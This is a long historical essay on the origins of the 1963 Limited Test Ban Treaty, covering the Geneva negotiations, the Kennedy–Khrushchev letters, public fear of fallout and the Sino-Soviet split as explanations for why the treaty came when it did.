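
When the Geneva talks resumed in March 1961, the Soviet delegate demanded that a three-member board representing the Communist, Western and neutral states run the control system, instead of the single official planned. He also complained that France was testing while the Soviet Union was not. In Vienna, Khrushchev promised Kennedy that he would not resume testing before the United States did. He broke this promise on 1 September with a series of tests that must have taken at least six months to prepare.

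Two days later, Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests that produced fallout. For the first time, the Western governments said national means of detection would be enough. The officials who drafted the offer mainly wanted to embarrass Moscow, though Jacobson and Stein believe they would have honored it. Khrushchev rejected the offer on 9 September.

Then, on 28 November, the Soviet Union proposed a three-environment test ban, which each side would police with its own instruments. The proposal included a moratorium on underground tests until the governments agreed on a control system as part of general disarmament. This Soviet draft covered all three environments nine months before the Western draft did, though histories of the treaty tend to focus on the American proposals.

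The Western governments rejected it in January 1962. They did not trust another moratorium so soon after the Soviet Union had ended the last one, and they wanted to be free to conduct their own atmospheric tests. But by then each side had proposed an atmospheric test ban without inspectors. Their remaining disagreement over such a treaty was about underground testing.

### How Vela changed the American position

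Vela, an American research program on detecting nuclear explosions, began to produce useful results in the spring of 1962. American scientists had estimated the number of Soviet earthquakes from records made in 1932 and 1936. With better data, they cut their estimate of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40, and above magnitude 4.0 from about 600 to 170. They also found that seismographs were five to ten times as sensitive in deep holes. On 1 May, instruments in the United States detected a French underground test in the Sahara of roughly 30 to 50 kilotons.

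Some results were discouraging. A test in loose sediment, for example, gave a signal only a seventh as strong as one in volcanic rock. Overall, though, detection looked easier than it had in 1958, and much easier than in 1959. An interagency committee in Washington spent the spring and early summer working out what to propose next.

One option was a new comprehensive treaty with fewer inspections, and with control posts run by each country's own citizens. Another was a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought the second option had the advantages of ending fallout, needing no inspectors and letting the United States keep testing underground. It also predicted that the Soviet Union would call the proposal a trick and demand a moratorium on underground tests. Kennedy's advisers approved the second option as a fallback on 1 August.

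They decided to present it at once partly because neutral governments liked the idea. On 25 July Brazil's delegate in Geneva had suggested starting with the environments where control was less of a problem, and by early August all eight nonaligned countries at the conference supported some kind of partial ban. In their *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing* of 27 August 1962, Kennedy and Macmillan expressed a "strong preference" for the comprehensive treaty but said they would sign the limited one if it was the most that the two sides could agree on.

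Vela contributed much more to the comprehensive draft, which failed, than to the limited one, which needed no seismic network on Soviet soil. The limited draft still carried some risk for the Americans. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that the United States had only a "very limited and unevaluated capability" to detect tests in outer space. The first satellites designed to detect them were not launched until the autumn of 1963.

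### The August draft and the 1963 treaty compared

The limited draft had a preamble and six articles. It differs from the 1963 treaty mainly in how it treats peaceful explosions and withdrawal.

| Subject | Western draft, 27 August 1962 | Treaty of 5 August 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned tests | In the atmosphere, above it and at sea | In the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
| Underground tests | Legal unless debris crosses the border | The same |
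| Helping others to test | Banned in the same environments | The same |
| Peaceful explosions | Allowed if the three original parties agree, or under rules in an annex | Banned in the three environments |
| International inspection | None | None |
| Withdrawal | On listed grounds, after a conference or a 60-day wait, with at least 60 days' further notice | On a party's own judgment that "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests, with three months' notice |
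| Amendment | Two-thirds of the parties, including the original three | A majority of the parties, including the original three |
| Government keeping the official text | One | All three |

When the Moscow talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev presented a shorter Soviet text. After a few days the negotiators agreed to work from the Western draft of August 1962, which is why the final treaty resembles it.

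Jacobson and Stein attribute the changes to ordinary bargaining. The Soviet negotiators refused to allow peaceful explosions in the three environments. The Western governments accepted this in return for an easier amendment procedure, which they hoped to use later to permit such explosions. The two sides spent two days negotiating over withdrawal. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, said that every sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway, while the Western delegates wanted a list of acceptable reasons. They compromised on a vague phrase about "extraordinary events". Three governments became depositaries of the treaty so that a regime that one of them did not recognize, such as East Germany, could sign with another.

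None of these changes has any obvious connection with Cuba. If the crisis had shaped the content of the treaty, its influence should appear in these changes. The comparison is strong evidence that it did not, but it doesn't show why Moscow eventually agreed to a text it had already seen and rejected.

### Moscow's rejection

The Soviet delegate rejected both Western drafts on the day he received them, according to The Press' *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals* (1962), a Reuters report from Geneva. He accused the West of trying to legalize underground testing. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, called the limited draft a loophole that would let the United States continue the arms race. He warned that the Soviet Union would have to keep testing if the West kept testing underground.

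The neutral delegates tried to close the gap by adding a moratorium on underground tests, which they tactfully called "a voluntary restraint". Arthur Dean, the American delegate, ruled this out. Godber agreed, saying "Once bitten, twice shy." Jacobson and Stein point out that the Western draft with a moratorium would have been almost the same as the Soviet proposal of November 1961. The two governments were therefore considering similar treaties and disagreed on one condition.

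But that condition was important, because a moratorium would have meant that the treaty temporarily stopped all testing, with only trust to enforce the underground part. Without a moratorium, the United States could have kept improving its weapons through underground testing, in which it had more experience.

### The letters of 28 September and 8 October

The gap was narrower in private. On 18 September Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin and mentioned the possibility of a short moratorium. Ten days later Khrushchev wrote to the president that he was pleased the Americans accepted the idea in principle.

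His first choice was still a comprehensive ban. British scientists had recently put forward the idea of black boxes, and he offered to accept two or three on Soviet territory and others near the borders. If the West was not ready for that, he would sign a ban covering the three environments "at this time", provided all the nuclear powers stopped underground tests while they negotiated a ban on them. He suggested a limit of five years. This was a real concession, because the Soviet proposal of 1961 had tied the moratorium to general disarmament, which might never come.

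But Khrushchev wrote that it was "impossible" for him to accept a three-environment ban if the Americans meant to keep testing underground. He also warned that if they resumed underground tests after five years, the Soviet Union would consider itself free to test in the atmosphere again. The treaty he had in mind might therefore have lasted only as long as the moratorium.

Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, two former ambassadors to Moscow, and secretly recorded the conversation. In *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, the transcript edited by Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues, Kennedy confirms that his brother had talked of "maybe for a period of six months". Bohlen called five years "nonsense". Thompson thought Khrushchev would settle for three years but doubted he would go below two and a half. Kennedy saw little advantage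 in a ban on underground tests that nobody could police for that long.

Kennedy also asked why Moscow would not accept a ban on atmospheric tests, and wondered whether the Soviet Union was less able to test underground. Bohlen said that this might be the reason, but that the Soviets might also fear some American scientific trick.

Kennedy replied on 8 October. He welcomed the black boxes but wanted more than two or three, along with "a modest number" of inspections. He saw no need for five years of talks about underground testing, and said he could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if those talks failed. He did not repeat his brother's suggestion of six months. Even so, he wrote that they were "within striking distance" of a three-environment treaty, and proposed to finish it by 1 January 1963, a date the neutral governments in Geneva had been pressing for since the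 summer. Negotiators were due to meet again on 12 November.

Kennedy's phrase "within striking distance" is the best evidence for the view that agreement was near, but it is best read alongside the letter he was answering. Kennedy meant a treaty that left the United States free to test underground, which Khrushchev had just called impossible. They did agree that national means of detection were enough for tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and that they wanted a result within three months. Kennedy may have sincerely thought the rest would follow, or he may have been encouraging a difficult correspondent.

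### Was the offer sincere?

Khrushchev wrote this letter while Soviet ships were carrying nuclear missiles to Cuba. In it he complained about American threats to the island and insisted that the Soviet Union had done nothing to provoke them. He also said that he had put the German question "on ice" until after the American elections in November. The talk of a test ban may have been meant to keep Kennedy calm until the missiles were ready.

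There are reasons to doubt it was only a trick. The Soviet Union had publicly proposed much the same bargain in November 1961, months before Khrushchev decided to send the missiles. And if he had wanted only to distract Kennedy, he could have offered more generous terms, since he would not have expected to keep them. Instead he spelled out the conditions under which he would start testing again. It seems more likely that he wanted both a test ban on his own terms and missiles in Cuba, and saw no contradiction between them. He may even have expected the missiles to strengthen his bargaining position when the talks resumed.

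Even if Khrushchev was sincere in proposing a treaty in his September letter, his deception about the missiles in Cuba weakens the case that agreement was close. The missiles were likely to be revealed before the target date of 1 January, whether the Americans found them or Khrushchev announced them. Kennedy would then have had to ask the Senate to trust a man who had just lied to him, because any treaty with an unpoliced moratorium would have depended on that trust.

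By June 1962 Brazil's delegate in Geneva, who was closer to the negotiations, had made a more cautious forecast. He feared that serious talks would have to wait until the end of 1963, when both sides had finished their current tests and studied the results. He was too pessimistic by a few months. But his reasoning did not involve a crisis, and it fits the timing of the treaty about as well as the idea that the leaders were about to sign in October 1962.

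Khrushchev offered a limited ban twice before the crisis, publicly in 1961 and privately in 1962, but each time he insisted on a moratorium on underground tests. Burr and Montford's statement that he rejected such a ban out of hand until the late spring of 1963 is therefore too strong. When he called for a three-environment treaty on 2 July 1963, he claimed that the Soviet Union had proposed it before. Jacobson and Stein, who wrote before the private letters were public, found no such offer in the record of the negotiations. The letter of September 1962 comes close to one, but it includes the underground moratorium, which Khrushchev had dropped by July 1963.

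## The view that fear of fallout forced the governments' hands

People in many countries had been demanding an end to nuclear tests for eight years before the missile crisis because they feared fallout. Some historians think this fear, and the protest it caused, pushed the three governments into the 1963 treaty. If they are right, the pressure that led to the treaty began well before the crisis.

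### How bomb debris got into milk

When a bomb splits uranium or plutonium atoms, it leaves about 200 radioactive isotopes. The heavier particles fall within a day. Large explosions throw finer debris into the stratosphere, where it can drift for a year or more before sinking and falling with rain or snow. It comes down fastest in spring, so debris from an autumn test in the Arctic could land on American farms the following April.

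Iodine-131 was one of the two isotopes that worried the public most. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days, but fresh milk gets from pasture to kitchen faster than that. The body collects iodine in the thyroid gland. An infant's thyroid weighs only about two grams, so a given amount of contaminated milk gives it roughly ten times the dose an adult's would receive.

Strontium-90 has a half-life of 28 years and behaves chemically like calcium, so the body builds it into bone, especially in growing children. Milk was a main source of it, but giving up milk would have been a mistake because milk contains less strontium per gram of calcium than the rest of the diet.

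The US Federal Radiation Council's *Estimates and Evaluation of Fallout in the United States* (May 1963) shows how far the Soviet and American tests of 1961 and 1962 had raised these strontium-90 levels. A strontium unit is one picocurie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium.

| Year | Strontium-90 in the American diet (strontium units) | Strontium-90 in New York City milk (picocuries per liter) |
|---|---|---|
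| 1959 | 13 to 18 at the peak | 9 |
| 1961 | 4 to 8 | 8 |
| 1962 | 8 to 13 | 14 |
| 1963 (forecast) | Up to 50 | About 30 |

The forecasts for 1963 were somewhat high. In the areas with the most strontium, milk averaged 26 strontium units that year, compared with the predicted 32.

Soviet tests had produced most of the new debris, but the highest readings of radioactive iodine in the continental United States came largely from American tests in Nevada. In 1962 Utah's health department measured more than 1,000 picocuries of iodine per liter of milk for about a week.

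The Council thought the risks were too small to justify changing anyone's diet. It estimated that the most exposed children would receive 465 millirems to their bones over 70 years, about a twentieth of what they would get from natural sources. A later UN survey, *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, reports that the worldwide average dose from testing peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a tenth of the yearly natural dose the Council assumed.

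The protesters exaggerated some dangers, but they had reason to worry. A tiny risk to each person can still kill many people in a large population. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 US government study that tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

### From Bravo to the marches

Alarm over fallout began with Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of eight megatons and got fifteen. Dangerous fallout covered about 5,000 square miles, reaching Marshall Islanders on nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew died. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

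Japanese officials made the panic at home worse by trying to calm it. To reassure shoppers, they checked tuna against the strictest standard available, and so found more and more contaminated fish, according to *Political Fallout* (Higuchi 2020), a history of the fallout controversy. Housewives led the antinuclear movement that followed.

The United States and Britain tried to keep the science of fallout separate from the question of a test ban. They sponsored a purely technical UN committee, UNSCEAR, which the General Assembly created in December 1955 (UNSCEAR 2008). The attempt failed because the experts disagreed in public. In June 1956 official American and British reviews gave similar reassurances about genetic damage but contradicted each other on whether strontium-90 would cause cancer. Campaigners in both countries began to demand a halt to testing as a precaution.

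During the moratorium, some scientists and citizens who distrusted the official figures took their own measurements. They found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and Higuchi writes that officials had to admit how little science supported their assurances. In St. Louis, a citizens' committee asked parents for their children's baby teeth, which preserve some of the strontium a child absorbed while the teeth were forming. The committee's first results, in November 1961, showed more strontium-90 in children born in 1954 than in those born a few years earlier.

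The protest movements grew alongside this research. In the United States they included SANE, a committee for a "sane nuclear policy", and Women Strike for Peace. The American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In Britain, the marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

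### What the leaders said about world opinion

Eisenhower and his advisers talked about this pressure often. In May 1954 he complained, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." In 1957 he said the government could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". The following April his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth the "moral isolation of the United States".

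These officials worried more about their country's reputation than about strontium. Eisenhower said that testing was "not evil" but that people had come to believe it was. The historian Lawrence Wittner quotes this remark in History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* as evidence that protest, rather than a change of heart, forced officials to negotiate.

Khrushchev also cared about foreign opinion, though partly as something to use against the West. Alexander Akalovsky, an American diplomat, says in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) that in 1957 the Soviets kept pressing for a permanent ban because they knew Washington would refuse it. When Khrushchev resumed testing in 1961, he felt the need to justify himself. In a 9 September statement, summarized in Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, he blamed Western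 threats over Germany and said his government had acted "with an aching heart".

### The argument from the treaty's shape

The best argument for this view comes from the treaty's text. The three governments banned tests in the places from which debris spreads around the world, and allowed them underground, where most of it stays put. Even underground, Article I, reprinted in The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963), forbids a small test that leaks debris across a border but allows an enormous one that doesn't. Governments that wanted only to slow weapons development would hardly have based the ban on where debris travels.

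The leaders had also cited fallout in proposals they made before the crisis. *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* (Kennedy 1961) named protection from "atmospheric pollution" as an aim of the September 1961 offer. When Kennedy and Macmillan presented their limited draft in August 1962, they promised that it would free people from the "dangers and fear" of fallout.

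However, the dispute over inspectors explains much of the same pattern, since a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater avoided that dispute. The two explanations are hard to separate because the debris that got into milk also revealed that a test had taken place, so a ban on the dirtiest tests was bound to cover mostly the tests that were easiest to detect.

Large underground tests spread little debris, but they shake the ground enough for distant instruments to detect. If the governments had considered only ease of detection, they might have banned these tests too, as the Americans had proposed in 1960. The fact that they did not ban them favors the fallout explanation a little. But the 1960 plan depended on control posts inside the Soviet Union, and both countries' weapons scientists had their own reasons for wanting to continue testing underground.

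Most of the protesters wanted to stop nuclear testing altogether. Some of the early support for a limited ban came from people who wanted testing to continue. In January 1959 John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission urged Dulles to offer a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Dulles thought this was politically impossible because the talks would collapse and the world would blame the United States. At that point public opinion was an obstacle to a three-environment ban.

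A ban on atmospheric tests alone became an attractive compromise once American opponents of arms control had developed ways to contain explosions underground. Higuchi argues that this technique and the loss of public trust together led Washington and London to seek such a ban. That seems right, because fear of fallout put pressure on governments to stop atmospheric testing but gave them little reason to give up underground tests, which left nothing the public could detect in its milk.

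### Alarm without a treaty

Public alarm probably could not force governments to sign a treaty, because it had not done so in the late 1950s. By then, the historian Paul Boyer writes in *From Activism to Apathy*, a "full-blown fallout scare" had spread across the United States. The scare helped to bring about the 1958 testing moratorium, but any of the three governments could end the moratorium whenever it liked.

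Public pressure to stop testing also produced more fallout in the short term, because the United States tested more before the moratorium began. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958) records that the two men discussed the growing foreign pressure to stop on 10 July 1958. Eisenhower was inclined to tell the Atomic Energy Commission that a political decision was probably coming soon, and that it should add any tests it really needed to the current series.

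The events of 1961 are harder still for this view to explain, because a direct appeal from world opinion failed to stop a Soviet test. On 27 October the UN General Assembly appealed to the Soviet Union not to explode a 50-megaton bomb, and three days later the Soviet Union exploded it, though the designers had reduced its fallout by drawing only about 3 percent of its energy from fission.

Kennedy held out longer. The White House (1961) had condemned the Soviet decision to resume testing as a "hazard to every human being", partly because of fallout. Wittner thinks that renewed protest rattled Kennedy, who waited eight months before ordering his own atmospheric tests. Some of the delay may have been because the laboratories needed time to prepare. By September 1962 he was weighing how much fallout he could defend to an ally, rather than whether to cause any. In the *Letter from President Kennedy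 to Prime Minister Macmillan, September 7*, he wrote that the last tests planned for 1962 would add only about 15 percent as much fallout as that year's earlier ones.

In *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, Hamblin concludes from the testing of 1962 that scientific arguments about health had a "tiny impact" on the governments. Hamblin thinks the governments were responding to a political problem, and included fallout in the treaty without having to decide whether the tests had harmed people. This is a good objection to the idea that the evidence on strontium persuaded anyone in power, but a weaker one to Wittner, who claims only that the governments gave in to pressure. They had resisted that pressure for years, however, so Wittner still needs to explain why they gave in when they did.

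### Why 1963, and what the crisis added

Fallout offers one explanation for why the test ban came in 1963. The heaviest period of nuclear testing in history ended in December 1962. Much of its debris fell the following spring, giving parents more reason than ever to worry about fallout in milk while the governments were moving toward the Moscow talks.

In August 1962, Kennedy had already offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, so he didn't need the fallout in milk in spring 1963 to persuade him. Khrushchev rejected the Western draft during the record period of testing and changed his mind later, though he faced neither a free press nor an opposition party. Fear of fallout therefore explains the treaty's content much better than its timing, and it explains least well the Soviet decision that made the treaty possible.

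This view explains ratification better. Burr and Montford partly credit years of antinuclear campaigning for the treaty's wide public approval in the United States, which helped Kennedy in the Senate. In his television address of 26 July 1963, Kennedy listed reduced fallout as one of the treaty's four benefits, along with stronger national security, lower tension and fewer new nuclear powers, according to the library's summary of the *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

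The crisis probably gave people who already feared fallout in their milk a recent reason to fear nuclear war as well. Even Wittner's *Looking Back*, which gives a private citizen a critical role in the treaty, says the crisis gave "new impetus" to the effort to ban tests. It is hard to say how much the crisis added to public pressure, because that pressure was already rising for other reasons. On 6 November 1962, nine days after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the General Assembly condemned all nuclear tests and asked for them to end by 1 January, but neutral governments had been asking for that deadline since the summer, before the crisis. Many people also blamed the tests for the bitter winter that followed.

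Events after 1963 suggest that fallout had mattered more to the public than the crisis did. Popular pressure to end testing faded once fallout was no longer a major concern, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*. Exhaustion, better relations with Moscow and the Vietnam War also drew people out of the movement. Still, if the memory of Cuba had sustained the movement, a treaty that removed no missiles would probably not have satisfied so many of its supporters.

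## The view that the Soviet quarrel with China decided it

The Soviet quarrel with China reached its worst point so far in the same few weeks that Khrushchev called for a three-environment ban, on 2 July 1963. The quarrel fits that date much better than the missile crisis or fear of fallout does. On this view, Khrushchev signed the treaty to isolate Beijing and to win over the communist parties and poorer countries whose support both governments wanted.

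### How the alliance broke down

The Soviet Union and China had been allies since 1950. Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, ordered a full-scale effort to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, and at first the Soviets helped. Burr and Richelson (2000) write in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that this aid began to break down in June 1959. When it ended, the Soviets had delivered neither the sample atomic bomb they had promised nor any of the key components for a plutonium complex.

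China made the broken promise public on 15 August 1963, ten days after the three powers signed the test ban. Its government said that in June 1959 the Soviet Union had torn up a 1957 agreement on "new technology for national defense" as a gift to Eisenhower, whom Khrushchev was about to visit. Clemens (1965), in *Moscow and Arms Control*, doubts that it was a gift, since the visit had not yet been arranged, and suspects that the original promise was vaguer than the Chinese claimed. But the Soviet government did not deny the charge. It complained only that China was revealing defense secrets and distorting the facts, as Hughes (1963) pointed out in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, a State Department intelligence memorandum.

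The two parties also disagreed about doctrine. In 1956 Khrushchev declared that capitalist and communist states could coexist and that a world war was no longer inevitable. In April 1960 the Chinese answered with a long polemic, "Long Live Leninism!". They argued that imperialism had not changed since Lenin's day, and that negotiating disarmament with imperialists misled the people. That summer Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet specialists working in China. In August, in a conversation quoted by the Cold War International History Project, Mao told the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh that Khrushchev could cooperate with America, England and France, but "only with China is it impossible".

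Beijing therefore objected to a test ban both because it implied that communists could reach agreements with Washington and because it would hinder a country that had not yet tested a bomb. According to China, Moscow told Beijing on 25 August 1962 that it had responded favorably to an American proposal under which the nuclear powers would not share their weapons and other countries would not make any. China sent a memorandum of protest on 3 September, six weeks before anyone in Washington knew about the missiles in Cuba, and sent others on 20 October 1962 and 6 June 1963.

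On 14 June 1963 the Chinese party sent Moscow an open letter attacking Soviet policy. The party's general secretary, Deng Xiaoping, then led a delegation to Moscow for talks that overlapped with Harriman's.

| 1963 | Moscow and Beijing | Moscow and the West |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | | Kennedy announces test ban talks in Moscow |
| 14 June | Chinese open letter | |
| 2 July | | Khrushchev calls for a three-environment ban |
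| 5 July | Talks with Deng open | |
| 14 July | Soviet reply to the letter | Harriman arrives |
| 15 July | | Test ban talks open |
| 20 July | Talks with Deng end | |
| 25 July | | Negotiators initial the treaty |

The Soviet reply was 35,000 words long. On the morning Harriman's talks opened, the CIA's *The President's Intelligence Checklist* (1963) reported to Kennedy that the Soviets and Chinese seemed unable even to agree on how to end their own talks. They eventually called the ending a "recess", at China's suggestion, and Taiwan Today reported that Khrushchev and Deng exchanged toasts at a farewell dinner. When Deng got home, Mao and the rest of the Chinese leadership went to the airport to applaud him.

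### Harriman's theory

The best-known statement of the China explanation is *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*, which Harriman sent from Moscow on 18 July, three days into the negotiations. Harriman reasoned that since Khrushchev could not get China to join the ban, he would try to sign up as many other countries as possible, leaving China alone in refusing to cooperate on a subject that stirred strong feelings in poorer countries. Harriman thought this explained why Khrushchev was so keen for France to join.

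Harriman's main evidence was a conversation with Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. In 1962 Zhukov had told him that if Washington and Moscow agreed on a ban, world opinion would force China to accept it. Harriman now asked whether Zhukov still thought so. Zhukov answered that "all 130 countries" should sign, and that poorer countries, especially in Africa, would then put extremely strong pressure on China. Harriman concluded that this would give Moscow a "trump card", because China was competing with the Soviet Union for those countries' support.

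Zhukov was well placed to know what the party wanted people to hear, but his remarks are not direct evidence of what Khrushchev thought. Harriman had repeatedly raised China with Khrushchev and Gromyko themselves, "so far without anything to show for it". He called the theory "too nebulous" to accept or to let affect his tactics. Writers who quote the telegram often omit that sentence.

Harriman had also come to Moscow hoping to find something of the kind. In January he had written to Kennedy that a test ban might be part of an understanding with Moscow that would let the two powers compel China to stop developing nuclear weapons. By 27 July he was more confident. Realtime1960s' *Harriman nuclear test ban received in Moscow with real rejoicing* (1963) quotes him telling reporters it was "fairly plain" that Khrushchev wanted to show the Chinese that coexistence could produce results. He may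 have learned more in the intervening nine days. But Kennedy now needed votes in the Senate, and senators were presumably more likely to support a treaty that embarrassed Communist China.

### What Moscow and Beijing did with the treaty

The events that followed fit the theory well. Many governments signed in Moscow, Washington and London, and Khrushchev called it "a referendum on all continents", as Time's *Cold War The Nonsigners* reported. The Chinese broadcast that the Soviet leaders' real aim was to compromise with the United States and keep a monopoly of nuclear weapons. Soviet propagandists likened the treaty's Chinese opponents to "madmen" such as Barry Goldwater, the conservative American senator. France also refused to sign, which made China's isolation slightly less complete.

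This shows that the treaty was useful against China in August. It is weaker evidence that Khrushchev wanted it for that purpose in July, since governments often find new uses for a treaty once they have it. China's denunciation is also limited as evidence of his motives because the Chinese government, though it knew a great deal about its dealings with Moscow, had strong reasons to describe any Soviet agreement with Kennedy as a plot against China.

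The treaty's design gives the theory some support. A comprehensive ban with control posts and inspectors would have taken years to set up, and the question of posts in China would eventually have come up. A three-environment ban required most countries only to sign, so a hundred governments could join within months. If Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing quickly, he also had a reason to stop insisting on the underground moratorium, which the Americans would not accept. However, no document shows him reasoning this way, and the design had been convenient for other reasons since 1961.

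### The CIA's three reasons

The CIA's *The New Phase of Soviet Policy* (1963), a secret memorandum written four days after the signing, named the conflict with China as one of three main factors. The others were Soviet economic trouble and divisions within NATO that Moscow hoped to exploit, above all over Germany.

They reasoned that Soviet leaders knew Beijing would attack any test ban without restraint, so deciding to sign one also meant deciding to "force the issue". Soviet leaders had chosen to quarrel publicly with China over nuclear war, and a test ban made China look belligerent and irresponsible on that subject.

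The analysts discussed the economy first, and their dates count against the view that the Chinese letter was decisive. By early June, before the letter and Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev had laid down guidelines for revising the economic plan. He wanted to move resources into fertilizer and synthetics, which the analysts expected to cost some 15 billion rubles over five to six years. The chemical industry needed the same scarce resources as advanced weapons, so he needed calmer relations with the West to justify the change. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman recorded that Khrushchev opened their first meeting by talking about the burden of military spending. He may have been making polite conversation, but his choice of subject may suggest that the burden concerned him.

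The test ban itself raises a similar problem. Kennedy could announce the Moscow talks on 10 June only because Khrushchev had already agreed to receive his envoy, and the Chinese letter came four days later. On 7 June a Soviet weekly, *New Times*, had noted that the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, supported a partial ban as being in both countries' interest. The letter may have encouraged Khrushchev to settle for a partial ban, but it can't have caused his interest in negotiating. This evidence does not rule out the quarrel as a cause, because the quarrel was much older than the letter.

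The analysts did not think Moscow expected the treaty to stop China from getting the bomb. Hughes agreed that it did nothing to slow the Chinese program and only cast "some onus" on Beijing for continuing. In private, Khrushchev belittled the danger. He told Western visitors that exploding one bomb was very different from producing an arsenal, and once even said that Chinese weapons would ease the Soviet Union's burden. Hughes dismissed that as bombast and suspected that Soviet leaders might secretly dread a nuclear China. But Moscow had stopped helping the Chinese program years earlier, and the treaty mostly added embarrassment for Beijing.

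### Kennedy's hopes of stopping a Chinese bomb

Kennedy was far more open about his wish to stop China. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Kennedy raised the problem with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, without success. On 22 January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a test ban treaty was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb, and that a treaty without China would "not be very meaningful".

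His officials considered drastic ways of making China comply. In April, at the Pentagon's request, the Joint Chiefs of Staff produced a long list that included sabotage, a blockade, air raids on nuclear plants, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. The chiefs were not enthusiastic about using force. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called overt military action "unrealistic", because even if it made China sign a treaty, nobody could be sure that China would keep to it. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender.

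Washington therefore tried to get that cooperation. In May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, proposed to Dobrynin a private exchange of views on China. Dobrynin complained instead about the Multilateral Force (MLF), a planned NATO nuclear fleet that would include West Germany. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the MLF, but Rusk objected. On 15 July Kennedy instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development, or accept American action to do so.

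Khrushchev did not respond. He played down the split, denied that a nuclear China would threaten him, and predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb, arguing that those without such weapons shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson think he could not have answered differently while some of his colleagues were dismayed by the quarrel. Discussing an attack on another communist state with an American envoy would have confirmed the accusations Deng was making against him elsewhere in the city.

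Kennedy went ahead with the treaty even though he knew by late July that China would not join and that Moscow would not help to coerce it. In January he had called a ban without China nearly meaningless. If stopping the Chinese bomb had been his decisive reason, he would be expected to hesitate at this point. On 31 July, six days after Harriman initialed the text, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack on China's nuclear facilities, which suggests that officials did not expect the treaty to stop the Chinese bomb. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

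Historians disagree about whether Kennedy also wanted to widen the split. Wang (2020), in *The Monolith Cracking*, reports that most of them, including Gordon Chang and Lorenz Lüthi, see the test ban as part of a "wedge strategy" to drive the two communist powers further apart. Wang argues that the administration wanted to exploit the quarrel without making it worse, partly because Moscow could restrain Beijing only if it kept some influence there. The U.S. Department of State's record of a National Security Council meeting supports Wang. In it, Edward Murrow, who ran the government's overseas information agency, said that his guidance forbade attempts to aggravate relations between Moscow and Beijing. But propaganda guidance is weak evidence of what Kennedy hoped for in private, and the treaty aggravated those relations whatever he intended.

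### A weapon, or a sign that Moscow had given up?

The quarrel could have led Khrushchev to sign in two ways. He may have wanted a treaty to use against China, or he may have wanted one for other reasons and held back until he no longer had an alliance to protect. The second possibility is easier to overlook, and it would also explain the delay after the missile crisis.

Clemens leans toward this view, arguing that the collapse of hopes for a reconciliation with China "probably helped remove the last inhibitions" in Moscow. The CIA analysts likewise took the treaty as proof that the Soviets thought the relationship was beyond repair unless China reversed course. In early 1963 Moscow was still trying to mend it, and signing an agreement with Kennedy would have wrecked the attempt.

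Khrushchev had not been very careful of Chinese feelings before, though. On 29 August 1962, four days after telling Beijing about the American proposal on the spread of nuclear weapons, his delegate in Geneva publicly offered a three-environment ban with a moratorium on underground tests. Clemens himself finds that China did little to restrain Soviet arms control policy even in 1957 and 1958, when the alliance was much stronger. In July 1963 Khrushchev called for the treaty three days before Deng's talks began, so he did not wait for reconciliation to fail, although he may have regarded the June letter as failure enough.

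Research in Chinese and Soviet archives helps to check these American guesses, mainly by showing who drove the split. In *Roundtable IX 25* (Xia, Mastny and colleagues, 2008), six historians discuss Lüthi's history of the split, which draws on both countries' records. Lüthi finds that Mao's ideology and domestic needs mattered more than security. Vojtech Mastny, one of the reviewers, concludes that Mao chose to end the alliance and that this puzzled the Soviets. If so, Khrushchev had little chance of saving the alliance by refusing to sign. But the CIA's picture of Soviet leaders coolly giving up on China may be too simple, since people puzzled by a quarrel often keep hoping to settle it.

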